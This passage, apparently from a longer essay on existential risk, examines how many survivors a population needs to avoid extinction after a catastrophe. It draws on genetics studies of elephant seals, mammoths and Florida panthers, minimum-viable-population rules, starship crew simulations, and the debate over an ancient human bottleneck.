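The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because b can fall. When inbreeding brings two copies of a harmful variant together in one individual, that individual may die young or have no offspring, and both copies disappear with it. Through this process, called purging, selection can remove variants that stayed hidden while the population was large. Purging works well against variants that kill or sterilise but badly against mildly harmful ones, because in a small population chance outweighs a slight disadvantage. Some of these milder variants become more common until every member of the population has two copies.

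Purging removes harmful mutations, but it does so through early deaths and childlessness, which a population of a few dozen can hardly withstand. Laboratory studies suggest that populations often die out in the process, as Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024) note in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, a study of the northern elephant seal.

Hunters killed so many northern elephant seals in the nineteenth century that people thought the species was extinct by the 1890s. A small group survived on Guadalupe Island, in the Pacific. By 1922 it had grown to about 350 seals, and by 2010 there were about 225,000. Hoffman and colleagues used DNA from 96 seals to estimate that the effective population size (Ne) fell to six and stayed there for about six generations. They also examined 219 seals that had died at a rescue centre in California. The more inbred seals were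 no lighter or thinner than the others, and no more likely to have died of an infection.

Purging probably explains part of this result. Hoffman and colleagues compared the genomes of twenty northern elephant seals with those of twenty southern elephant seals, a closely related species that never went through such a severe bottleneck. The northern seals had about 236 apparently harmful variants each, and the southern seals about 366. But the northern seals had more harmful variants in double copy, about 202 against 164, and nearly all of these were shared by the whole species. Comparing more inbred northern seals with less inbred ones cannot detect the harm from these shared variants, because they affect every seal equally.

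*Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal*, a separate study of 260 modern and 8 historical genomes, reports that inbreeding has also harmed the living population. It reduced the breeding success of both sexes and impaired adult females on their long feeding migrations. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this is consistent with their own results because breeding success depends on many more genes than resistance to a particular disease does, so purging protects it less. The species has done well despite this harm, though it might have recovered faster without it.

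It may also have been lucky. Hoffman and colleagues simulated the bottleneck a hundred times under each of five limits on how many seals the environment could support while it lasted. Every simulated population died out when the limit was 50, as did 98 per cent at 100 and 41 per cent at 250. None died out at 500 or 1,000. When the researchers repeated the simulations without harmful variants, no population died out. The number of seals alive at the worst moment was much lower than the limit, averaging about 23 in the populations that survived a limit of 250. These simulations are the most direct evidence here that harmful variants can decide whether a population survives, though the exact percentages depend on assumptions about how harmful the variants are.

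### Six thousand years on Wrangel Island

Woolly mammoths lived for much longer with the effects of a bottleneck. About 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Wrangel Island off from Siberia and stranded a few mammoths there. Dehasque, Morales and colleagues (2024) analysed 21 mammoth genomes from Siberia in *Temporal dynamics of woolly mammoth genome erosion prior to extinction*. Fourteen came from the island and seven from older mainland animals, according to a press report on the study, *Last surviving woolly mammoths were inbred but not doomed to extinction* (2024). The island population began with at most eight individuals, grew to 200 to 300 within twenty generations, and stayed about that size for the rest of its 6,000 years.

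A population with an Ne of 300 keeps about 72 per cent of its diversity over 200 generations, according to the formula for heterozygosity. That fits the slow decline in diversity in the mammoth genomes fairly well. The mammoths also lost diversity in the immune genes of the major histocompatibility complex. Selection gradually removed the most harmful mutations, but milder ones kept accumulating almost until extinction. Dehasque and colleagues infer that the mammoths suffered from inbreeding depression for hundreds of generations after their numbers had recovered.

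None of this seems to have made the population shrink. Love Dalén, the study's senior author, rejects the idea that genetic problems doomed the mammoths and thinks some sudden event killed them. National Geographic more cautiously suggests that the accumulated mutations probably did not kill the mammoths but contributed to their extinction. We can't yet tell which is right, because the latest genome is from about 300 years before the extinction. The two explanations are compatible, since a population with weakened immune genes might be more likely to succumb to a sudden event such as a new disease. In either case, a population founded by eight mammoths, far below Hanson's threshold of a hundred people, lasted longer than recorded human history.

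### The Florida panther

By the mid-1990s, only 20 to 30 Florida panthers remained, more than 1,000 kilometres from the nearest other pumas. Before then, most had kinked tails, over half of the males had undescended testicles, and some panthers had holes in their hearts. Models predicted extinction within 25 to 40 years unless pumas arrived from elsewhere. In 1995, wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas, and five of them bred.

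*Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue* (Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results using data collected on 1,192 panthers over forty years. The proportion of panthers with kinked tails fell from 85 per cent among those born before the release to 22 per cent in the most recent group, and undescended testicles fell from 55 to 7 per cent of males. Effective population size (Ne) rose from 2.7 to about 62, and the population grew more than fivefold. The benefits were still visible five generations later.

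There was no second population of Florida panthers without Texan pumas for comparison. *Why Not the Best?* reports that some researchers had doubted the release was necessary, arguing that the defects had only minor effects on survival and breeding. But within the same population, panthers with Texan ancestry also did better than those without it, which is hard to explain if genes made no difference.

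The new genes helped mostly by masking harmful variants. Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity*, found that the original panthers were on average about as closely related as siblings in an ordinary population. After the release, heterozygosity more than doubled, so fewer panthers had two copies of the same harmful variant, but the number of harmful variants did not fall. A rescued population also has to grow for the benefit to last. In their simulations, the gain in survival and breeding faded within twenty generations if Ne stayed at 50, and had almost disappeared after a hundred.

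Simulations of an isolated group of Amur tigers also suggest that genetics can account for most of the extinction risk to a very small population. In *The genetic status and rescue measure for a geographically isolated population*, the group had a 98 per cent chance of dying out within a hundred years when inbreeding depression was set at 6.26 lethal equivalents, and a 13.5 per cent chance with no inbreeding depression. This conclusion holds only if the assumed number of lethal equivalents is about right.

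### Human founder populations

The atoll of Pingelap in Micronesia had about a thousand inhabitants when a typhoon struck in the eighteenth century. The storm killed 90 per cent of them, and hunger soon reduced the rest to about thirty, according to Sakai, Nakazawa and Abraham (2020), in *Health and Diet among People Living in an Isolated Area*. Science News' *Gene mutation for color blindness found* puts the number of survivors at twenty. One male survivor carried a recessive variant that causes achromatopsia, a condition in which people see no colours, see poorly and find bright light painful.

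Between 5 and 10 per cent of Pingelapese people now have the condition, compared with about one person in 30,000 elsewhere. *Molecular Mechanisms Governing Sight Loss in Inherited Cone Disorders* puts the figure at 10 per cent and reports that another 30 per cent are carriers, so the variant makes up about a quarter of all copies of the gene. The twenty survivors had forty copies between them, one of which was the variant, so it has become about ten times as common since the typhoon. This is a founder effect, the lasting genetic influence of the few people who began a population. If the man had died in the storm, the condition might never have appeared on the island.

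Founder effects are less dramatic in larger groups, but they still last for generations. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, descend largely from 443 people who settled in three colonies after emigrating in 1874. They now number about 45,000, and some inherited diseases are unusually common among them. *Development of a diagnostic DNA chip* describes a test that screens them for thirty recessive disorders. The population of Tristan da Cunha, a remote Atlantic island, began with seven founders, more than one of whom had asthma. *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response* reports that 36 per cent of the islanders have it. In most populations the figure is below 10 per cent.

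All these populations survived, and the Hutterites multiplied a hundredfold. Inherited disease caused a lot of suffering but didn't stop them from growing. Their survival is weak evidence about a global catastrophe, though. The Hutterites lived among millions of other people and had access to modern farming and medicine, and even the Pingelapese had neighbours on other islands. Nobody studies the inherited diseases of communities that died out, so the available examples are bound to make small populations look safer than they are.

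### How much genetics adds to x

If several thousand survivors stayed in contact and had children at an ordinary rate, genetics alone would probably add almost nothing to x. Even if their Ne were only 500, they would lose just 1 per cent of their heterozygosity in ten generations. Some effects might still be measurable. Whaling reduced the Ne of humpback whales in the Southern Ocean to about 370, and *Humpback whale genomes reflect the increased efficiency of commercial whaling* reports that today's whales have lower diversity and more harmful variants that are expressed. But those whales appear to be recovering in most areas.

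With a few dozen breeding adults, the outcome would depend mainly on how quickly they multiplied. If their numbers doubled every generation, inbreeding would stay modest and genetics would add little to x. If food shortages or disease kept them at that size for ten generations or more, inbreeding could lower child survival enough to turn a stable population into a shrinking one. With fewer than ten breeding adults, genetics could well be the main reason for extinction, though the mammoths are a warning against treating it as certain. (The 50/500 rule, which the next section discusses, is an attempt to turn reasoning of this kind into minimum sizes.)

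The elephant seal simulations may exaggerate the danger for humans at a given number of survivors. A few male elephant seals father most of the pups, so Ne is perhaps a tenth of the number of seals alive. Humans usually share parenthood more evenly. But humans also grow up slowly and have few children, which makes it harder for a small population to recover its numbers.

Some species seem to die out too quickly for genetic decline to play much part. *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample* describes an animal that lived close to the time its species died out, yet its genome shows no sign of recent inbreeding. If hunger or violence killed a small human group within a generation or two, inbreeding would hardly have time to begin.

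The Florida panthers recovered because pumas were brought in from Texas, but after a global bottleneck there would be no unaffected humans to bring in. Separate groups of survivors that had become inbred could still restore much of their diversity by intermarrying, because drift would have removed different variants in each group. Ten isolated groups of fifty people would be in much more genetic danger than one group of five hundred, but even a few marriages between the groups each generation would remove much of the difference.

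## How few survivors would be too few?

Inbreeding is only one of the ways a small group can die out. To account for all of them, conservation biologists use the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time under given conditions. The number therefore depends on how long the group has to last and how much risk is acceptable. If its size and circumstances never change, a group with a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. The number also depends on the group's skills and surroundings. Two hundred people may be enough if they are farmers in a mild valley, but not if they are office workers in a nuclear winter.

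A population that survived a global disaster would not have to last ten thousand years at its initial size. If five hundred people increased by 2 per cent a year, they would number about 3,600 after a century and would have escaped most of the special dangers of small numbers. The critical period is the first few generations, before growth is well under way.

### The 50/500 rule

The best-known general minimum is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. It calls for an effective population size (Ne) of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. According to *Neutral Genetic Diversity in Mixed Mating Systems*, the figure of 50 came from livestock breeders' experience. At that size, inbreeding rises by 1 per cent a generation. Franklin derived the figure of 500 from theory, as the size at which new mutations add heritable variation as fast as genetic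 drift removes it, which is about a thousandth of the variation per generation.

In 2014, Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook proposed doubling both numbers. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, explains that an Ne of 100 is meant to keep the loss of fitness from inbreeding below 10 per cent over five generations. By the formulas in the previous section, a 10 per cent loss at that size implies about 4.3 lethal equivalents, almost the same as the estimate for red deer calves. With the same number of lethal equivalents, an Ne of 50 would mean a loss of about 19 per cent.

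Simulations of an Australian fish, the Macquarie perch, support the higher figure. In *Severe consequences of habitat fragmentation on genetic diversity*, populations with an Ne below 100 began to suffer from inbreeding within ten years, or less than two generations, while one with an Ne of 257 showed no effect for at least fifty years. *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* notes that other geneticists, including Ian Jamieson and Fred Allendorf, think the original rule is sufficient. It also found that the otters of England and Wales have an Ne clearly below 500, the rule's long-term threshold, even though their population is expanding.

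All these figures have to be converted into census sizes, the numbers of living individuals. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a finding that effective size averages 10 to 11% of census size across 102 species, and a suggestion that census size should be five to ten times the effective size.

| Aim | Ne under Franklin's rule | Census size | Ne if doubled | Census size |
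|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inbreeding in the short term | 50 | 250–500 | 100 | 500–1,000 |
| Keep the ability to adapt in the long term | 500 | 2,500–5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000–10,000 |

Humans might need a smaller population than this, because they usually share parenthood more evenly than most animals. If Ne were a third of the census, 150 people would meet Franklin's short-term minimum. The same fish study cites estimates of the minimum viable population for 102 vertebrate populations, with a median of 5,816 adults. A human group that stayed below 5,000 would lose some of its capacity to adapt over many generations, but falling below that number would not doom it.

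### Runs of bad luck

A few dozen people can die out by chance even if they are healthy and well fed. In the simplest model, each person has a constant chance of dying and a constant chance of having a child. If the birth rate is λ, the death rate is μ, and births exceed deaths, the chance that a group of n people eventually dies out is

(μ/λ)^n

If births exceed deaths by 10 per cent, a group of ten people has a 39 per cent chance of dying out, a group of fifty has a chance of just under 1 per cent, and a group of a hundred has a chance of less than one in ten thousand. If births do not exceed deaths, any group is certain to die out eventually, whatever its starting size.

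The model ignores sex, so it understates the danger to very small groups. If a group has only five children in a generation, there is a one in sixteen chance that they are all boys or all girls. With twenty children, the chance is about one in half a million. A small group may also run short of partners. A band of thirty might contain only a handful of unmarried adults, most of them siblings or cousins, and if they refuse to marry relatives, births may stop even though everyone is fertile.

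These kinds of bad luck matter little above a few hundred people, because misfortunes that strike people independently average out, but a disaster that strikes everyone at once can wipe out a large population as well as a small one. If ten thousand people live in one valley and each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a flood, an epidemic or a war that kills them all, they have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, the same as ten people would. If they split into ten settlements far enough apart to face separate disasters, the chance that at least one lasts the century is about 99 per cent. But splitting up makes inbreeding worse, as the previous section showed, and small settlements are more exposed to chance deaths. Survivors would be safest in several settlements of at least a few hundred people each, with some marriage between them.

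### What a pause in births does

A disaster would probably lower the birth rate for a while, through hunger, illness or despair. The physicists Assaf, Kamenev and Meerson calculated how such a drop affects a population that normally keeps a steady size in *On population extinction risk in the aftermath of a catastrophic event* (2008). In their model, individuals give birth at a constant rate and die at a rate that rises with crowding. Without a catastrophe, the population fluctuates around its steady size for an extremely long time before a chance run of deaths wipes it out. In the simplest version, the catastrophe stops all births for a period T, measured in average lifetimes, after which the birth rate returns to normal.

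An ordinary growth equation predicts that the population will always recover, because the equation leaves out chance. When chance is included, the pause adds roughly e^(−S) to the probability of extinction, where

S = 2S0/(1 + e^T)

and S0 measures how secure the population was beforehand, since it could expect to last about e^(S0) lifetimes. The formula holds when births only slightly exceed deaths in an uncrowded population. One of their test cases has a steady population of 800 and a birth rate 8 per cent above the uncrowded death rate. The table applies the formula to it.

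| Births stop for | Population falls to about | Added probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lifetime | 280 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 lifetimes | 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2.5 lifetimes | 60 | 1 in 200 |

The risk rises so steeply because S is in the exponent. Assaf and colleagues also found that the population is about as safe as one whose steady size is the harmonic mean of the normal size and the size at the end of the pause. The smaller size counts for much more in this mean, so a population that falls from 1,000 to 100 is about as safe as one that always numbers 182.

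The exact probabilities don't apply to humans. The model doesn't include age, so anyone still alive when the pause ends can have children. Among humans, a complete halt in births for about forty years would leave almost no women young enough to have children, and the species would die out however many people were still alive. The model also leaves out inbreeding and any further disasters during the recovery. But for humans too, a few extra years of low births can do far more damage to a group that is already small.

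### Crews for starships and Mars

Several researchers have calculated how many people it would take to found a settlement beyond Earth, or to keep a spaceship inhabited for many generations. As with the survivors of a disaster, nobody could join these groups later. The estimates range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands.

*HERITAGE* (Marin, 2017) describes the two best-known early estimates of how many people a multi-generation space voyage would need. The anthropologist John Moore used a program designed to simulate the migrations of small human groups, and concluded that a 200-year voyage needed 150 to 180 people. They would start as young, childless couples and have children late to prevent overcrowding. When Marin simulated this crew, it shrank to about a third of its original size in 200 years, and about a fifth of those left were inbred to some degree. Cameron Smith, also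 an anthropologist, estimated in 2014 that a five-generation voyage needed 14,000 to 44,000 people, enough to keep the descendants genetically healthy even if a disaster struck on the way.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, extended the voyage to 6,300 years, the time a ship would take to reach the nearest known planet outside the solar system at the speed of the fastest space probe. When the rule was a fixed average of two children per woman, every crew died out, because some people are infertile or die young and two children per woman are too few to replace the parents. Moore's 150 people lasted about a tenth of the journey. A crew of 14,000, 93 times as large, lasted about 1,300 years, only about twice as long.

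They then made the rules for having children depend on how full the ship was. Women had three children on average while there was room, and couples stopped conceiving when the ship was 90 per cent full. This approach still failed if women could have children only between 35 and 40, as Moore had proposed, but succeeded if they could start at 33 or earlier. With a complete ban on inbreeding and a starting age of 32, about half of the simulated voyages succeeded with 50 people, at least 94 per cent with 68, and all with 98.

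The figure of 98 depends heavily on that ban. Crews that started with 60 people reliably reached their destination when the rules allowed inbreeding coefficients of up to 10 per cent. With the ban, three of ten sample voyages failed within the first thousand years because too few people could find a permitted partner. Each simulation included a disaster that killed 30 per cent of the crew in the year 2500, when the ship was nearly full, but Marin and Beluffi did not test an earlier disaster in detail. They ran each case a hundred times, so even if every voyage succeeded, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent.

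In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), the aerospace engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated how many people it would take to do all the work needed to stay alive on Mars, from making oxygen and growing food to raising children. A larger group can specialise and share a greenhouse or a water system, so each person needs to work fewer hours. At 110 people, the hours required per person drop below the hours available. This number is close to 98 only by coincidence, because the calculation does not include genetics or chance deaths.

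| Estimate | Minimum | Period | What drives the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years | Fixed couples who have children late |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Five generations | Preserving genetic diversity through a disaster |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | A ban on inbreeding, with births adjusted every year |
| Salotti | 110 | Open-ended | Enough hands to run a small industrial society |

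Smith's figure looks unusually high mainly because he was aiming for more than survival. He told Live Science, in *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*, that populations in the low hundreds can probably last for many centuries. He compared planning a voyage around the bare minimum number of people to an airliner taking off with just enough fuel to reach its destination runway.

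For survivors on Earth, the low estimates are too optimistic in some ways. Marin and Beluffi's crews are healthy, unrelated people aged about twenty, half of them women, with a life expectancy of around eighty and plenty of food. A hundred plague survivors would include children, the old and the sick. But they would not have to make their own air, and a ship's capacity would not limit their numbers.

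### Rodriguez on collapse

Luisa Rodriguez considered how likely the collapse of civilisation would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She judges extinction "exceedingly unlikely" after a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and machinery intact, and "very unlikely" after a nuclear war and nuclear winter that kill 90 per cent and leave 800 million people. She thinks it "fairly unlikely" even after a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99 per cent and leaves 800,000.

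She is optimistic about food mainly because survivors would have a "grace period" when they could live on what was left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Billions of survivors would use up these stocks in a year or less, and she expects many to die fighting over them. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last fifty years, so they would decay before they ran out. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them could carry on without modern industry.

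History gives some reason for doubt. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well, but they starved and fell ill because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez answers that later survivors would have books. She checked a popular survival manual for the knowledge that several lost expeditions had lacked, and found nearly all of it. A nuclear winter would be harder to survive, but it would cool the southern hemisphere by perhaps 5 to 10 degrees, compared with 10 to 30 in the north, and last ten years at most. She thinks farming would remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after such disasters, replied that the crops hardy enough to grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter are now mostly grown far away, so tropical farmers might not be able to get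 the seed without long-distance cooperation.

She then argues that scattered groups make extinction much less likely. If k groups each have a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is q^k. With 80 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, humanity has a 45 per cent chance of extinction. With 800 groups of 1,000 and the same chance of each dying out, the chance of extinction is about one in 3,000.

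This calculation makes fragmentation look safer than it is. A group of 1,000 is more likely to die out than a group of 10,000, so q should rise as the groups get smaller, and a group of ten would hardly ever last on its own. The groups' chances of survival also might not be independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the disaster leaves behind something that would kill every group, such as a disease that persists in animals, the risk of extinction is at least 5 per cent however many groups there are.

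Small groups would therefore have to find one another. If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly across all land outside Antarctica, neighbouring bands would be about 40 kilometres apart. She expects many of them to meet within a generation, helped by roads, rivers, cities to scavenge in, signal fires and perhaps home-made radios. They might avoid each other at first for fear of infection or attack, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for decades. With only 8,000 survivors, the bands would be about 400 kilometres apart, and meetings would be far less certain.

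Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. She calls the work a first step, and says she spent about an hour each on whether groups would find one another and whether they would survive natural disasters. She takes the minimum viable population to be 100 to 1,000 people. According to a reply to her post, that figure comes from Hanson's paper, so the two are not independent sources for it.

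The guess seems too pessimistic if the survivors are reasonably close together. Suppose 8,000 people form eight groups of a thousand. Extinction within a generation would be as likely as not only if each group had a 92 per cent chance of dying out in that time, which is hard to believe for a thousand people with tools, books and some stored food. If the same 8,000 people are scattered in bands of ten, the guess may be too optimistic. The distribution of survivors could matter more than a tenfold difference in their number.

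The analysis leaves out some dangers, including a second catastrophe and extinction after centuries of stagnation, both of which count towards x. One commenter also pointed out that survivors might regain access to weapons of mass destruction before rebuilding the treaties and governments that restrain their use.

### One woman and a store of sperm

The forum post *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low* claims that a single woman in a bunker could repopulate the planet if she had a large store of sperm and food. The claim is not absurd genetically. With one woman and many donors, Ne is just under four, and about one eighth of heterozygosity is lost in the first generation. Her grandchildren would not be inbred if her daughters also used sperm from new donors, but they would be if the store failed and her children, who would be half-siblings, had to have children with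 each other.

Chance is a much bigger problem. Suppose the woman and all her female descendants have six children each, and half of the children survive to adulthood, as in the previous section. Each birth then has a one in four chance of producing a daughter who grows up. The chance that the first woman has no such daughter is (3/4)^6, or 18 per cent. Later generations could have the same bad luck, so her line has about a 34 per cent chance of dying out eventually. With five women, the chance that all five lines die out is about 0.4 per cent, if each line's survival is independent of the others.

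Even 34 per cent is generous, because it assumes that the woman is fertile, gives birth safely without help, and lives long enough to bring up the children. If she died while the eldest was six, the whole species would probably die with her. She would also have to keep the sperm frozen for decades, until her daughters were grown, with no one to repair the equipment. One woman might be enough, but it is wrong to claim that she would be. Marin recommends that a starship carry frozen sperm, eggs and embryos to supplement its crew, which is a more sensible use for them.

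A reply to the post quotes Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation. He thinks a few hundred men and women in one place ought to have enough genetic variety to repopulate the world. He cites Maori DNA, which implies that New Zealand's founding population included about seventy breeding women, and so a little over twice that many people in total. Hanson took similar evidence to mean seventy people in total. Dartnell adds that even at 2 per cent growth a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, such a group would need eight centuries to reach the world population at the time of the Industrial Revolution.

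### Islands and refuges

If small differences in the number of survivors matter this much, it may be worth preparing places where more people would survive. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Live Science that a refuge must above all be able to isolate its people from the source of harm. New Zealand and Australia did this for a time during the coronavirus pandemic, largely keeping the virus out. Baum also suggests building a dedicated refuge, like the seed vault in Svalbard, and eventually one away from the Earth, though he would rather prevent catastrophes.

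Islands have the advantage that many people already live and farm there. If New Zealand escaped a global plague, five million people would survive together, enough to avoid a harmful genetic bottleneck. Island countries like New Zealand are also among the most likely to keep farming through a nuclear winter, but Denkenberger warns that migrants might overwhelm them.

A purpose-built refuge would hold far fewer people, but its planners could choose them. A hundred unrelated young adults, half of them women, have much better prospects than a hundred random survivors. In the formula from the first section, a refuge can turn an outright extinction into a bottleneck, and can also lower x by keeping the survivors together. It would be unwise to rely on only one. If each refuge had an independent 50% chance of failing, three refuges would all fail only one time in eight. They would also have to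 differ in kind, because an isolated refuge could still lose its harvest, and one with stored food could still be infected by someone entering it.

### How likely is later extinction?

No study has measured x for a human population of any size. The ranges below are judgements about its average across many possible bottlenecks, including those that scatter the survivors or damage the climate.

| Survivors worldwide | Plausible range for x | Main danger |
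|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30–90% | No group is large enough to last, or one local disaster kills the only one that is |
| 10,000 | 10–60% | Groups stay apart while food is short |
| 1 million | 1–20% | A lasting cause that threatens every group at once |

With 1,000 survivors, even someone who accepts Hanson's threshold of a hundred people should expect that the survivors will often be too scattered for any group to reach it. If all thousand were together on good land with tools and seed, x could be well below 30 per cent, since neither inbreeding nor chance deaths would be much of a threat. With 10,000 survivors, the upper end of the range reflects Rodriguez's guess, and the lower end reflects the likelihood that at least a few groups of several hundred would form. With a million, almost every threat would have to be global to matter. The upper end for a million allows for Rodriguez's view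 that extinction is "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 survivors, and for later disasters that she leaves out.

With 1,000 survivors, the chance that they die out (x) could be high enough by itself to push the average share of the future lost (B) above one half, the point at which Parfit's ranking reverses. With a million survivors, x alone could not push B that high, so the comparison would depend on whether their descendants rebuilt and what they built.

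## Did our ancestors come close to extinction?

Nobody can measure x by experiment, so people often look to the distant past, when our ancestors were few and lived through ice ages with stone tools. If they came through a bottleneck, perhaps future survivors would too. The most dramatic evidence for such a bottleneck comes from the genomes of 3,154 living people. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used them in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* to estimate that our ancestors had an effective population size (Ne) of only about 1,280 between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. This was long before *Homo sapiens* appeared, some 300,000 to 200,000 years ago.

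According to Hu and colleagues, Ne fell by 98.7 per cent in the crash, from about 98,000. Their estimates of Ne during the bottleneck, based on ten African populations, range from 770 to 2,030. The crash happened as ice ages became longer and more severe and Africa probably suffered a long drought. Few human fossils from Africa or Eurasia date from between 950,000 and 650,000 years ago, as we would expect if few people were alive then. At the end of the bottleneck, numbers rose about twentyfold. Hu and colleagues suggest that control of fire may have helped, since early evidence for it includes a site in Israel from about 790,000 years ago.

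The figure of 1,280 is an effective population size (Ne), which is smaller than the number of people alive. If Ne was between a tenth and a third of the census size, there were about 4,000 to 13,000 people. An Ne of 1,280 exceeds both thresholds in the 50/500 rule, even if they are doubled to 100 and 1,000. A population of that size would lose much of its genetic diversity over 117,000 years, but conservation geneticists would not normally expect inbreeding to wipe it out. Droughts and epidemics would have been a greater danger, especially if everyone lived in one region.

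### How genes record population size

Any two copies of a gene in living people descend from a single copy in the past. If we trace the two lineages backwards, the chance that they merge in any one generation is 1/(2Ne), which is also the fraction of its heterozygosity that a population loses each generation. Lineages therefore tend to merge sooner in smaller populations.

Mutations provide indirect evidence of when lineages merged. A mutation can pass only to the descendants of the person in whom it arose, so common mutations tend to be older than rare ones. Geneticists count how many mutations appear on one copy of the genome in their sample, on two copies, on three, and so on, and call the result the site frequency spectrum. If a population has always been the same size, it should have half as many mutations on two copies as on one, and a third as many on three. Departures from this pattern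 are evidence that the population grew or shrank. Hu and colleagues wrote a program, FitCoal, that calculates the spectrum a proposed history would produce and searches for the history whose spectrum best matches the observed one.

A bottleneck 900,000 years ago is hard to detect in this way. Suppose Ne has averaged about 27,000 since then, as Hu and colleagues estimate for African farming populations. At any one place in the genome, the lineages of everyone in the sample will have merged into just three or four by the time of the bottleneck, however large the sample. Most of these then merge during the bottleneck. It affects only the oldest variants, so researchers have to combine faint evidence from many places in the genome.

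We can check how much diversity such a bottleneck would destroy. At 24 years a generation, the length that Hu and colleagues assume, 117,000 years is 4,875 generations. The share of heterozygosity left at the end is

(1 − 1/2,560)^4,875 ≈ 0.15

so the population would lose about 85 per cent. New mutations make little difference, because such a small population cannot hold much diversity. They would raise the share left from 15 to about 16 per cent.

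Hu and colleagues give a smaller loss of 65.85 per cent, but they measure the effect on people alive today, whose ancestors have had about 34,000 generations since the bottleneck to accumulate new variants. A rough calculation with an Ne of 98,130 before the bottleneck, 1,280 during it and 27,080 afterwards gives a similar result, with diversity today about 68 per cent lower than if the population had gone straight from 98,130 to 27,080.

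### The dispute over FitCoal

The idea that numbers fell at about this time is older than FitCoal. A 2010 paper, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, used the ages of genes' common ancestors to estimate past population sizes. At about 19 per cent of the places examined in the genome, the common ancestor was more than two million years old. The expected share would be about 2 per cent if Ne had always been 10,000, and nearly 100 per cent if it had always been 100,000. The best fit was a fall from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. But an Ne of 10,000 is eight times as large as the one Hu and colleagues propose, and hardly amounts to a near-extinction.

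Some experts doubted the more severe version from the start. Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum, who reviewed the paper before publication, pointed out that people occupied several sites during the supposed bottleneck, as Ashworth reported in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*. Stringer thought this could mean that there was no bottleneck or that it affected only part of the human population. Fossils may not settle the matter soon, because the record from this period is sparse and too old for ancient DNA, according to *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary by Stringer and Nick Ashton. Muttoni and Kent (2024), in *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa*, are more sympathetic and link the bottleneck to a movement of people out of Africa at about the same time.

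FitCoal showed the bottleneck directly in all ten African populations but in none of the forty non-African ones. This is also puzzling because non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, as Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) point out in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, so both groups must have had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago.

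Hu and colleagues attributed the missing signal in non-African populations to a later bottleneck in the small group that left Africa. Many of the lineages that could have reached back to the earlier bottleneck merged during the later one. When they simulated a population with both bottlenecks, FitCoal missed the earlier one. When they fixed the recent part of the history in advance and reran the analysis on one of their two datasets, they found an ancient bottleneck of about 1,450 breeding individuals in all 19 non-African populations. So the missing signal does not refute their claim, but a bottleneck that appears only after this adjustment is weaker evidence than one that appears without it.

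Deng and colleagues' more serious objection is that very different histories can produce almost the same frequency spectrum. They took the spectrum that the severe bottleneck would produce and used another program, mushi, to find a smoother history that also fitted it, with only a mild decline. They then simulated genomes under this smoother history and tested three programs. Relate and MSMC2, which also use the arrangement of variants along the genome, roughly recovered the mild decline. FitCoal reported a sharp, severe bottleneck that was not in the simulated history. Deng and colleagues had given FitCoal the exact expected spectrum, so random noise could not explain the error.

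If this test is sound, FitCoal can infer a severe bottleneck where there was none. But the test cannot rule out a bottleneck among our ancestors, because if two histories fit the spectrum equally well, the one with the bottleneck might be true.

In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) more directly compared models with and without the bottleneck, and found that the one with the bottleneck fits the data worse. This is stronger evidence against the bottleneck than if both models had fit equally well. However, both models assume a single population in which people choose partners at random, so Cousins and Durvasula could not rule out a severe bottleneck in one part of a divided population.

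FitCoal's developers replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations of how lineages merge. FitCoal matched this benchmark in 194 of 215 frequency categories and was at most one generation out in the others, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). Mushi was out by about two orders of magnitude. When the team simulated genomes with a severe bottleneck, FitCoal recovered the bottleneck but mushi did not. The team also found no significant difference between the bottlenecks they inferred for Africans and non-Africans.

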